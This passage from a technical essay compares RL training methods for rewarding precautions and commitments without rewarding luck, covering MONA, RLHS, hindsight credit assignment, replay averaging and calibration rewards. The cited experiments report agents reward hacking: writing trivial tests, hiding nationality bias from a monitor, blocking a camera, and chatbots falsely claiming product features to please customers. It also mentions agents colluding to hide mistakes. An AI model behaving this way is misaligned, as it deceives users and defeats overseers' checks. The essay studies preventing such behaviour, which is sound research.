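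To reward paying, the overseer must score the policy by its expected payoff before the toss. When the agent pays, she calculates what agents that pay in this situation receive on average, giving heads a probability of one half even though she knows it didn't happen. She therefore gives a reward of 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing. Requests occur in half of all episodes, so a policy gradient's expected estimate of the slope is ½ × 4,950 = +2,475, compared with −50 when the reward is the money the agent receives. The estimate of +2,475 is half the true slope, but it has the right sign, so the agent learns to pay. Oesterheld mentions that the action in his model could be a whole policy, but he leaves aside the dispute over whether to judge policies or single acts.

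The agent could also state its policy before the toss, and the overseer could score that statement. Nobody knows yet how the coin will land, so even an interim score favours a policy of paying. But training could then reward the agent for stating good plans rather than following them, so the plan has to be binding, like the hitchhiker's irrevocable payment order.

The coding agent that promised documentation can also be scored from either viewpoint. Writing the documentation scores −2 on its own but +18 as part of a policy that earns users' approval.

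An overseer who scores policies has to choose whose probabilities to use. Demski proposes using those of the person the AI serves. The overseer also has to decide which commitments deserve protection, since some threats also have positive expected value before the outcome is known.

### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a form of early approval at Google DeepMind, partly on language models. They designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Although they did not set out to protect commitments, the method also changes how training treats them.

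MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA maximize different totals at each step:

ordinary: reward for this step + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and it must not depend on what happens next. Training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so it doesn't reinforce an action for setting up a trick that earns reward several steps later.

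In the database job, MONA gives the backup an immediate reward of −2. If the overseer values the protection at its true average of 5, the total is +3 and the agent learns to make backups. If she gives no approval, the total is −2 on every job. Under ordinary training, the agent could still learn the backup's value from the losses that followed when it skipped one, but MONA deliberately keeps those later losses from affecting the reward for skipping it. MONA also prevents an agent from learning to keep its word for the sake of future jobs with the same user. Every commitment whose benefit comes in a later step therefore depends on the overseer's approval.

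#### The experiments

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held over ten random seeds.

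In the second, an agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues made the "correct" decisions match the applicant's nationality every time and match their finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and an incorrect one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 by describing English applicants' finances more negatively than Welsh ones', which the monitor missed. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

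This is better evidence for short-sighted training than for good approval, because the results hardly changed in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality.

In a variation on the loan task that is more relevant to hindsight, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone. Short-sighted training no longer helped, because the approval now depended on the outcome.

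In the third experiment, the agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could earn more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. The ordinary agent learned to do this, while MONA's agent pushed in one box as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that if the approval equals the future value an expert would obtain from each resulting situation, MONA's agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the future value a perfect policy would obtain, the agent is optimal. Overseers will rarely have estimates that good.

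#### Six ways to construct approval

The paper ranks six designs roughly from safest to least safe, starting with those that depend least on outcomes. The right-hand column applies each design to the database job.

| Basis for approval | How the overseer would judge a backup |
|---|---|
| Her prediction, if she finished the task herself | Would she want one before making the alteration? |
| Her prediction, if the agent finishes the task | Is one worthwhile, given how the agent is likely to proceed? |
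| A more powerful predictor's estimate | What risk does a prediction market or research team report? |
| A simulated outcome, with the overseer finishing | What happens when she alters a copy of the database? |
| A simulated outcome, with the agent finishing | What happens when the agent alters a copy? |
| The real outcome | Did the data survive? |

The last design amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting an action's value, assuming the agent will finish the task, will often be the right choice, but they did not measure how safety changes across the whole range of designs.

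Their order suits reward hacking, where any route from the outcome to the reward is a possible leak. It suits precautions less well, because the harm to precautions comes from rewarding the single outcome that happened to occur. Repeated trials on a copy of the database would show how often the alteration destroys data, and an overseer who knew that rate would score backups better than one who relied on intuition.

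### Approval from a trained model

Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval for the agent on the grid from a policy known to be correct. A real developer would need to learn the overseer's judgement from examples. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the same task to compare exact approval with approval that was noisy, wrong in specific ways or learned from data. In the learned versions, one simple model predicted the probability of the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of cheating, and approval was the difference between the two.

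| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the top two rows from data that the MONA team had released and trained only the agent in the bottom row. That agent mostly failed at the task, and an agent that can't push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat. Heath makes this point too and adds that most results come from a single run. His agents trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have produced either competence or cheating.

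The study shows how much can be lost when a learned overseer replaces a perfect one, but not how much of that loss a longer training run would recover. It also did not test the designs based on simulated outcomes, so the claim that safety falls as approval depends more on outcomes remains largely untested.

### When foresight fails

An overseer who judges actions in advance can reward only what she understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against champion Lee Sedol that top players thought looked like a blunder and recognized as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose mistakes they considered detectable and not yet catastrophic.

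Scoring decisions before the outcome is seen can put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose an agent trained on thousands of past jobs can tell which databases are about to fail, but its overseer cannot. If the agent needs her approval, it has no reason to use that knowledge, while a rival company that rewards results will benefit from such knowledge. Careful judgement also takes a lot of resources. If assessing an action takes ten times as many resources as choosing it, she can assess only a small fraction of actions directly.

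An overseer who scores a decision before seeing its outcome still lets results into the reward if she approves of whatever has worked before. She would be a poor judge of almost anything if she refused to consider past results. But a script that stops a database from reporting errors will have an excellent record, so an overseer who relies on records will approve of it, even if she never sees how the present job turns out.

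An agent can also manipulate scores based on foresight. MONA removes the incentive for tricks that bring reward in later steps, but the agent can still gain by making its current action look better than it is. Advice is harder to check than a backup because its value depends on facts that the listener may not know.

#### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show how badly rewarding a chatbot for immediate approval can go wrong. In their main setting, a chatbot in an online shop advises a customer with a particular need, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid,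 so the best purchase scores 1.

One group of chatbots learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a simulation had shown what the customer bought and whether it met their need, a method the researchers call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator during training.

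The chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers by misleading them. One claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, whereas a chatbot trained with simulated hindsight said that none of the options had it. When Llama 2 7B was trained with a policy-gradient method, immediate feedback led to an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Simulated hindsight reduced satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18.

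The researchers then tested chatbots based on Llama 3 8B with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
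| Regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The difference is large, and it held with real customers as well as simulated ones. The models are old and small, and the shop is artificial. But the incentive doesn't depend on either, because any adviser rewarded before the customer can check the advice gains by overstating it.

The result is evidence against early scoring by someone who knows less than the agent. Oesterheld assumes an overseer who knows everything the agent knows, but these customers could not see the product features. An overseer who could see the full feature list would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution without waiting for a purchase. Building such an overseer gets harder as agents come to know more than the people checking them.

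### How simulated hindsight differs from a real outcome

Liang and colleagues distinguish two values that an evaluator might report. Foresight value is the average utility according to what the person believes after talking to the AI, so the AI can raise it by changing those beliefs. Hindsight value is the average utility according to a simulator, a separate model of the world that has not read the conversation. The simulator may be wrong, but nothing the AI says in the conversation can bias it in the AI's favour. In one test, the simulator was the small chatbot's own underlying model, which predicted outcomes less accurately than a larger simulator. Utility still reached +0.12, compared with +0.18 using the larger one.

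A real job happens only once, but a developer can simulate it many times. Over 1,000 simulated jobs without a backup, the average loss would be about 5, with a standard error of 0.7. The developer can also simulate the same job with a backup to see what losses the backup prevents.

These advantages depend on averaging. Liang and colleagues define hindsight value as an average, but in their training the evaluator sees sampled outcomes and judges which of two interactions was better. This does little harm in the shop example, because the chatbot can usually see whether a product is suitable, so luck plays only a small part. In the backup example, an evaluator who compared one simulated job with a backup to one without would still prefer the job without a backup 95% of the time. She would need to see the average loss or the full range of results instead.

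The simulation also has to begin before the coin toss and include an Omega that responds to the agent's policy. If it begins when Omega asks for $100, paying scores −100 however many times the simulation runs. Liang and colleagues' simulations begin after the chatbot has given its advice, so they would miss the value of any promise whose benefit had already arrived.

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback for a different reason. They class flattering the user as a single-step problem and would address it by helping overseers judge better. They also cite their loan experiment as a warning about rewarding simulated consequences. Their results are compatible with those from the shop experiment. In the shop, the simulation measured what the designers cared about, which was whether the customer got a suitable product, and the weak point was the evaluator's beliefs. In the loan task,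 the measure itself was biased, so showing the approver more of the consequences gave the agent more to exploit.

For database jobs, a developer could combine the two approaches. The overseer would see the average results of many simulated runs, with and without a backup, and score the agent's choice before the real alteration began. Her score would reflect evidence about consequences, but not how this job turned out. The simulator would have to include the rare failures, and the agent must not be able to influence it.

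## Using outcomes without rewarding luck

An overseer who scores decisions before their outcomes are known can misjudge the odds, and she can correct her estimates only by looking at outcomes. Developers can instead keep outcomes in the reward and try to remove the effect of luck. Several methods do this well for precautions, but they help with promises only if the developer also changes where the episode starts or makes the promise binding.

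### Baselines that use later information

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) describes a girl, Alice, who plays football with children she has never met. She makes mistakes, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1. Alice knew nothing about Megan beforehand, so an ordinary baseline is 0, which corresponds to an even chance of winning. The win then gives every action Alice took, including her mistakes, an advantage of +1.

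Megan's skill became clear during the game, and nothing Alice did caused it. The baseline can therefore take it into account. If teams with such a strong player win 90% of their games, their average reward is 0.8, so Alice gets only +0.2 for the win and would have got −1.8 for a loss. The credit for an action becomes

G − V(s, Φ)

where G is the return, Φ is the later information, and V(s, Φ) is the average return in situation s when the later information is Φ. An ordinary baseline is V(s), which averages over everything that might happen later.

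The method requires Φ to be statistically independent of the action, given the situation. The baseline then subtracts the same amount from the credit for every action, so the expected update doesn't change. Mesnard and colleagues proved that under this condition the average squared credit, a measure of how noisy the updates are, is never higher than with an ordinary baseline.

In the database example, Φ can be whether the alteration was destructive. Suppose the agent makes a backup half the time. When the alteration is destructive, the return is −2 with a backup and −100 without, so the baseline is −51 and making the backup gets a credit of +49. When the alteration is harmless, the baseline is −1 and making the backup gets a credit of −1. The average credit is 0.05 × 49 − 0.95 × 1 = +1.5 for making the backup and −1.5 for skipping it. Both averages are the same as with an ordinary baseline.

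With the new baseline, the average update is right, but 95% of individual updates count against making a backup, because every harmless job either penalizes making one or rewards skipping it. With an ordinary baseline, only 47.5% do. The new baseline still halves the average squared credit, from 240 to 121, because it shrinks the rare large updates. But the only updates that favor the backup come from the 5% of jobs where the alteration was destructive, so clipping large updates would be especially harmful.

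#### Information that depends on the action

Suppose a developer uses "the data were lost" as Φ instead of "the alteration was destructive". A backup prevents data loss but doesn't affect whether the alteration was destructive. Only jobs without a backup lose data, so the baseline for jobs with a loss is −100, and skipping the backup gets a credit of 0. In the remaining jobs, the baseline is about −1.03, so making a backup gets a credit of about −0.97 and skipping it gets about +1.03. Training therefore no longer penalizes the losses, and the agent learns to skip every backup.

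Mesnard and colleagues also give a correction for information that depends on the action, but it works only if every action is still possible given that information. If data was lost, there was no backup, so the correction can't be used here.

The main method trains a neural network to compute Φ as a summary of the rest of the episode. Training rewards summaries that help predict the return and penalizes those that help a second network predict the action. (ESPER also trains networks against each other to remove luck from its labels.) If the summary still reveals the action, the baseline subtracts part of the action's effect as if it were chance. This happened in a simple task when rewards had almost no random noise, and the method did worse than an ordinary policy gradient. It did much better than the policy gradient when the noise was large.

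#### Early experiments

The idea goes back to Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, who measured how strongly a later event points back to an action. One version multiplies each later reward by

probability of the action, given the later state / probability of the action under the policy

If an agent makes a backup half the time and loses data only when it skips the backup, the ratio after a loss is 1 / 0.5 = 2 for skipping and 0 for making one. Each loss of 100 therefore counts as 200 against skipping. Losses occur in 2.5% of all episodes, so skipping gets its correct value of 0.025 × −200 = −5.

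Another version conditions on the final return and gives an action the credit (1 − π/h) × G, where h is the probability of the action given that return. The proof assumes that every return could have followed any action. This is false for the backup, since a return of −2 is possible only if the agent made one. If p is the probability of a backup, the expected update is then p(1 − p)(7p − 2), but the correct value is 3p(1 − p). An agent that makes backups less than 29% of the time would learn to make even fewer.

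Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small tasks, averaging results across 100 runs. On each task, at least one version beat a standard policy gradient. The version based on later states did best when long stretches of random reward separated a choice from its effect. On another task, that version stopped helping when the researchers hid the states from the agent.

Mesnard and colleagues tested the new method on larger tasks. In one, an agent could pick up a key in the first room, collect apples in the second and use the key to open a door in the third. Opening the door earned a reward of 1, while each apple earned either 1 or 10, depending on the episode. This random variation made the key's value hard to detect. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the new method learned to open it quickly and consistently.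 These experiments are several years old, and the agents moved around simple grids.

### Counterfactual Shapley credit

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) propose a newer method that replays the episode. They argue that the earlier methods still confuse skill with luck because they judge each action separately and miss how actions work together. In their example, an agent's first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action decides whether it earns 0 or 1, while on the luck branch a coin toss decides. Li and colleagues argue that when the agent earns 1, its first action deserves more credit for choosing the skill branch than the luck branch, and its last action on the luck branch deserves none. Of the methods they compared, only their own met both requirements.

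Their method replaces some actions in a recorded episode with new choices from the same policy and simulates what would have followed. It reuses the recorded chance events until the replay differs from the original, then draws new ones. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, to average what each action adds across the possible combinations of replaced actions.

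Li and colleagues proved that the resulting credit gives the same expected update as the ordinary return. Their criticism therefore matters less for training than their example suggests, because credit only has to be right on average for a policy gradient to work. In practice, the new method helps by reducing noise. In a 100-step task where only the first action mattered and every reward was very noisy, it found the best policy in all of its runs, compared with about 58% for a basic policy gradient and 5% for PPO, a widely used refinement.

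On a 100-step version of the two-branch task, several older methods did as well as the new method or better when rewards had no noise, but the new method did best with noisy rewards. In another task, the agent had to resist small immediate rewards for up to 25 steps to reach a larger one. Every older method collapsed by 15 steps. The new method lasted longer, but only when combined with a way of revisiting important episodes. It also used more simulation in total because each episode needed 16 replays.

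All of these tasks are tiny, and the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. It also assumes that chance events at different steps are independent.

### Replaying a decision with chance redrawn

A developer with such a simulator can use a simpler method. She reruns the chosen action many times from the moment of decision, with new random events each time, and scores the action by its average return. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention repeated runs from the same state as an established way to reduce noise.

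The table compares the credit each method gives an agent that makes a backup half the time.

| Episode | Share of episodes | Ordinary baseline | Baseline that includes the hazard | Shapley credit | Average of many replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, harmless alteration | 47.5% | +1.5 | −1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Backup, destructive alteration | 2.5% | +1.5 | +49 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| No backup, harmless alteration | 47.5% | +3.5 | +1 | +1 | −1.5 |
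| No backup, destructive alteration | 2.5% | −96.5 | −49 | −49 | −1.5 |
| Average squared credit | | 240 | 121 | 62 | 2.25 |

Every method gives the backup an average of +1.5 and skipping it an average of −1.5, but only averaging many replays also gives the right sign in every episode. Training would therefore still favor the backup after clipping, filtering and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as it would with early scoring by a well-informed overseer. Unlike the overseer's scoring, averaging replays doesn't require anyone to know the risk beforehand.

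However, the simulator must redraw everything the agent could not have known. If a hidden fault makes the alteration certain to destroy the database, every replay on that database will end the same way, so the developer would need to replay the decision on many databases that look the same to the agent. With a 5% risk of losing 100, she needs about 210 replays without the backup before the backup's advantage of 3 is twice the standard error. With a 0.1% risk of losing 5,000, she needs about 11,000.

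For a promise, as with simulated hindsight, the replay must start before the uncertainty resolves. It must also change the agent's whole policy, not just the payment, so that Omega's prediction changes too.

A baseline that uses later information cannot teach an agent to pay Omega. Suppose the agent pays half the time and the baseline includes the result of the toss. After tails, the credit for paying changes from −2,575 to −50, and the credit for refusing changes from −2,475 to +50. Refusing still gets 100 more credit than paying, so the agent still wrongly learns to refuse, although from less noisy data.

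### Oversampling rare losses

When losses are rare, many replays are needed to observe them, but a simulator can make them more frequent. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, raised the frequency of rare events in simulation. To compensate, they gave those events less weight, multiplying by the true probability of each event divided by its simulated probability.

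Suppose the simulator raises the risk of losing 5,000 from 0.1% to 50%. A loss then gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and a harmless job gets 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. The agent now sees a loss in half of its unprotected jobs instead of one in a thousand, but each loss counts as −10 and each harmless job as 0, which gives the correct average of −5. Without the weights, skipping the backup would average −2,500, and the agent would learn to take precautions that cost far more than they are worth.

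Frank and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the simulated probability of rare events as it learns, so that they appear in proportion to their contribution to the total value. In a test with events of probability 1 in 1,000, it was more accurate than a standard method given 2,300 times as many steps of experience. In a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm settled on simulating a failure about every 54 days, and it estimated the network's value much faster than the standard method.

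The policy was fixed in both tests, so the algorithm learned how good the policy was but did not improve it. Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to learning a policy in *FIRE*, for a problem very close to the database example. A mobile network runs each user's service on a nearby server and can use extra storage to keep a backup on another server in case the first fails. They warn that if failures occur in training only as often as they really do, the algorithm may learn that backups are not worth the storage. In their simulations, standard Q-learning failed to prepare for server failures, while the version that oversampled failures avoided much of their cost.

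Both methods assume that the agent's actions do not affect how often the rare event happens, and that the developer knows its true probability. If she enters 0.01% for a risk that is really 0.1%, skipping the backup will average −0.5 and the agent will learn to skip it. A kind of failure missing from the simulator will have no effect on training.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Developers can also use outcomes to teach the agent what the risks are, and leave the choice of action to a separate rule. A scoring rule grades a stated probability after the event. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best score on average. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared error. If an event has true probability p and the agent states q, the average penalty is

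p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what the agent states, so the average penalty is lowest when q = p. For an alteration with a 5% risk of destroying the database:

| Stated risk | Penalty if harmless | Penalty if destructive | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.0500 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.1100 |

An agent that denies any risk gets the best score 95% of the time, but an honest forecast scores better on average. The agent can then follow a fixed rule to make a backup whenever the stated risk is above 2%, the level at which a backup becomes worthwhile. Because the rule is fixed, training never penalizes a backup for going unused.

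Training should score forecasts of whether an alteration will be destructive, rather than whether data will be lost. If it scores forecasts of data loss, an agent that already makes backups in 90% of jobs will see a loss in only 0.5% of them. It will learn to forecast 0.5%, which is below the threshold for making a backup, and stop making backups. Scoring forecasts of destructive alterations requires someone to record them even when a backup prevented data loss.

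The agent must also not be able to gain by making its own forecasts come true. An agent rewarded only for accuracy could get a perfect score by forecasting a 100% risk of losing the database and then destroying it.

The Brier score gives only a weak incentive to take very rare risks seriously. Stating 0% when the true risk is 0.1% raises the average penalty by one millionth. A logarithmic score, which is also proper, gives an infinite penalty if an event the agent called impossible happens. But an infinite penalty makes training less stable and causes another problem when developers combine the forecast score with other rewards.

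#### Language models trained on forecasts

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The model receives the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. They call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

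A model can't increase this reward by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model should choose the answer most likely to be right and state its confidence honestly. With the logarithmic score, however, an honest model with a 50% chance of being correct would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

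In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration gap on six other tests |
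|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated overconfidence on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On other tests, rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse than it was before training, while RLCR roughly halved the original gap between confidence and accuracy, to 0.21. An agent that misjudged the risk to a database by that much would still make many poor decisions about backups.

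Later work builds on the same reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) generalizes it to other proper scoring rules, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also takes the model's confidence from statements in its reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model picks from a fixed list of options at random, according to its own probabilities. The reward is 1 if the option was right and 0 if not, minus the probability the model gave it. If the model picks "harmless" after giving it a probability of 95%, the reward is 0.05 if that is right and −0.95 if it is wrong. These average to zero if the true probability is 95%, so training doesn't change a well-calibrated model on average. The expected update is exactly half the update from directly minimizing the Brier penalty. According to the paper, direct training reaches the same result with less noise when the right answer is already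 known.

These results are good evidence that outcomes can teach language models honest probabilities, but weaker evidence about precautions. Damani and colleagues' questions had fixed answers, so the model was uncertain only because it lacked information. Bereket and Leskovec's gene-editing experiment involved real chance, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation made the model badly overconfident even though it was trained with a proper score. A model could also state the right risk and still skip the backup, so the developer must make the agent's choice follow from its forecast.

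### Making commitments binding

Forecasts do not help when a promise falls due, because nothing is uncertain by then. A developer can instead attach a consequence to breaking the promise, so that an agent trained with an ordinary policy gradient can learn to keep it.

A formal contract can lead learning agents to keep their promises by changing their rewards. Suppose a supplier's agent can deliver goods that cost it 5 and are worth 20 to a buyer's agent, which has promised to pay 10 after delivery. Without a contract, the buyer learns not to pay, so the supplier learns not to deliver, and both get nothing. Now suppose they sign a contract under which the system automatically takes 15 from a buyer that receives the goods but doesn't pay, and gives it to the supplier. Paying now costs the buyer 10 and refusing costs 15, so the buyer learns to pay. The supplier then gains 5 by delivering, and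 the buyer gains 10.

As with the hitchhiker's payment order, training can credit the act of signing with the delivery that follows. Neither agent has to predict the other's character, but the system must be able to detect broken promises. If it catches only half of them, the penalty must exceed 20 for paying to be the better choice.

Developers can also reward an agent directly for keeping a commitment, as *RLVP* did by checking actions against rules, or ask an overseer to approve of the agent keeping it. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 3 each time it keeps a promise to write documentation, and writing the documentation lowers its reward by 2. The agent gains 1 from every promise it keeps, so it learns to make promises nobody needs. Deducting 3 for each broken promise instead avoids this. The agent still does better to keep a promise and lose 2 than to break it and lose 3, but it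 gains nothing by making a pointless one.

Either approach can preserve commitments that an agent should drop. A user may no longer want the documentation, or a supplier may have delivered faulty goods. To allow for such cases, a contract can let the person who received the promise release the agent, and it can state the conditions for payment.

Harmful commitments are a bigger problem. A penalty of 60 for every broken commitment would teach the negotiating agent to carry out its threat to cancel the supplier's contract after a refusal, even though cancelling costs the company 50. Two agents that agreed to hide each other's mistakes could also use an enforceable contract to hold each other to the agreement. Developers should therefore not enforce threats or secret agreements.
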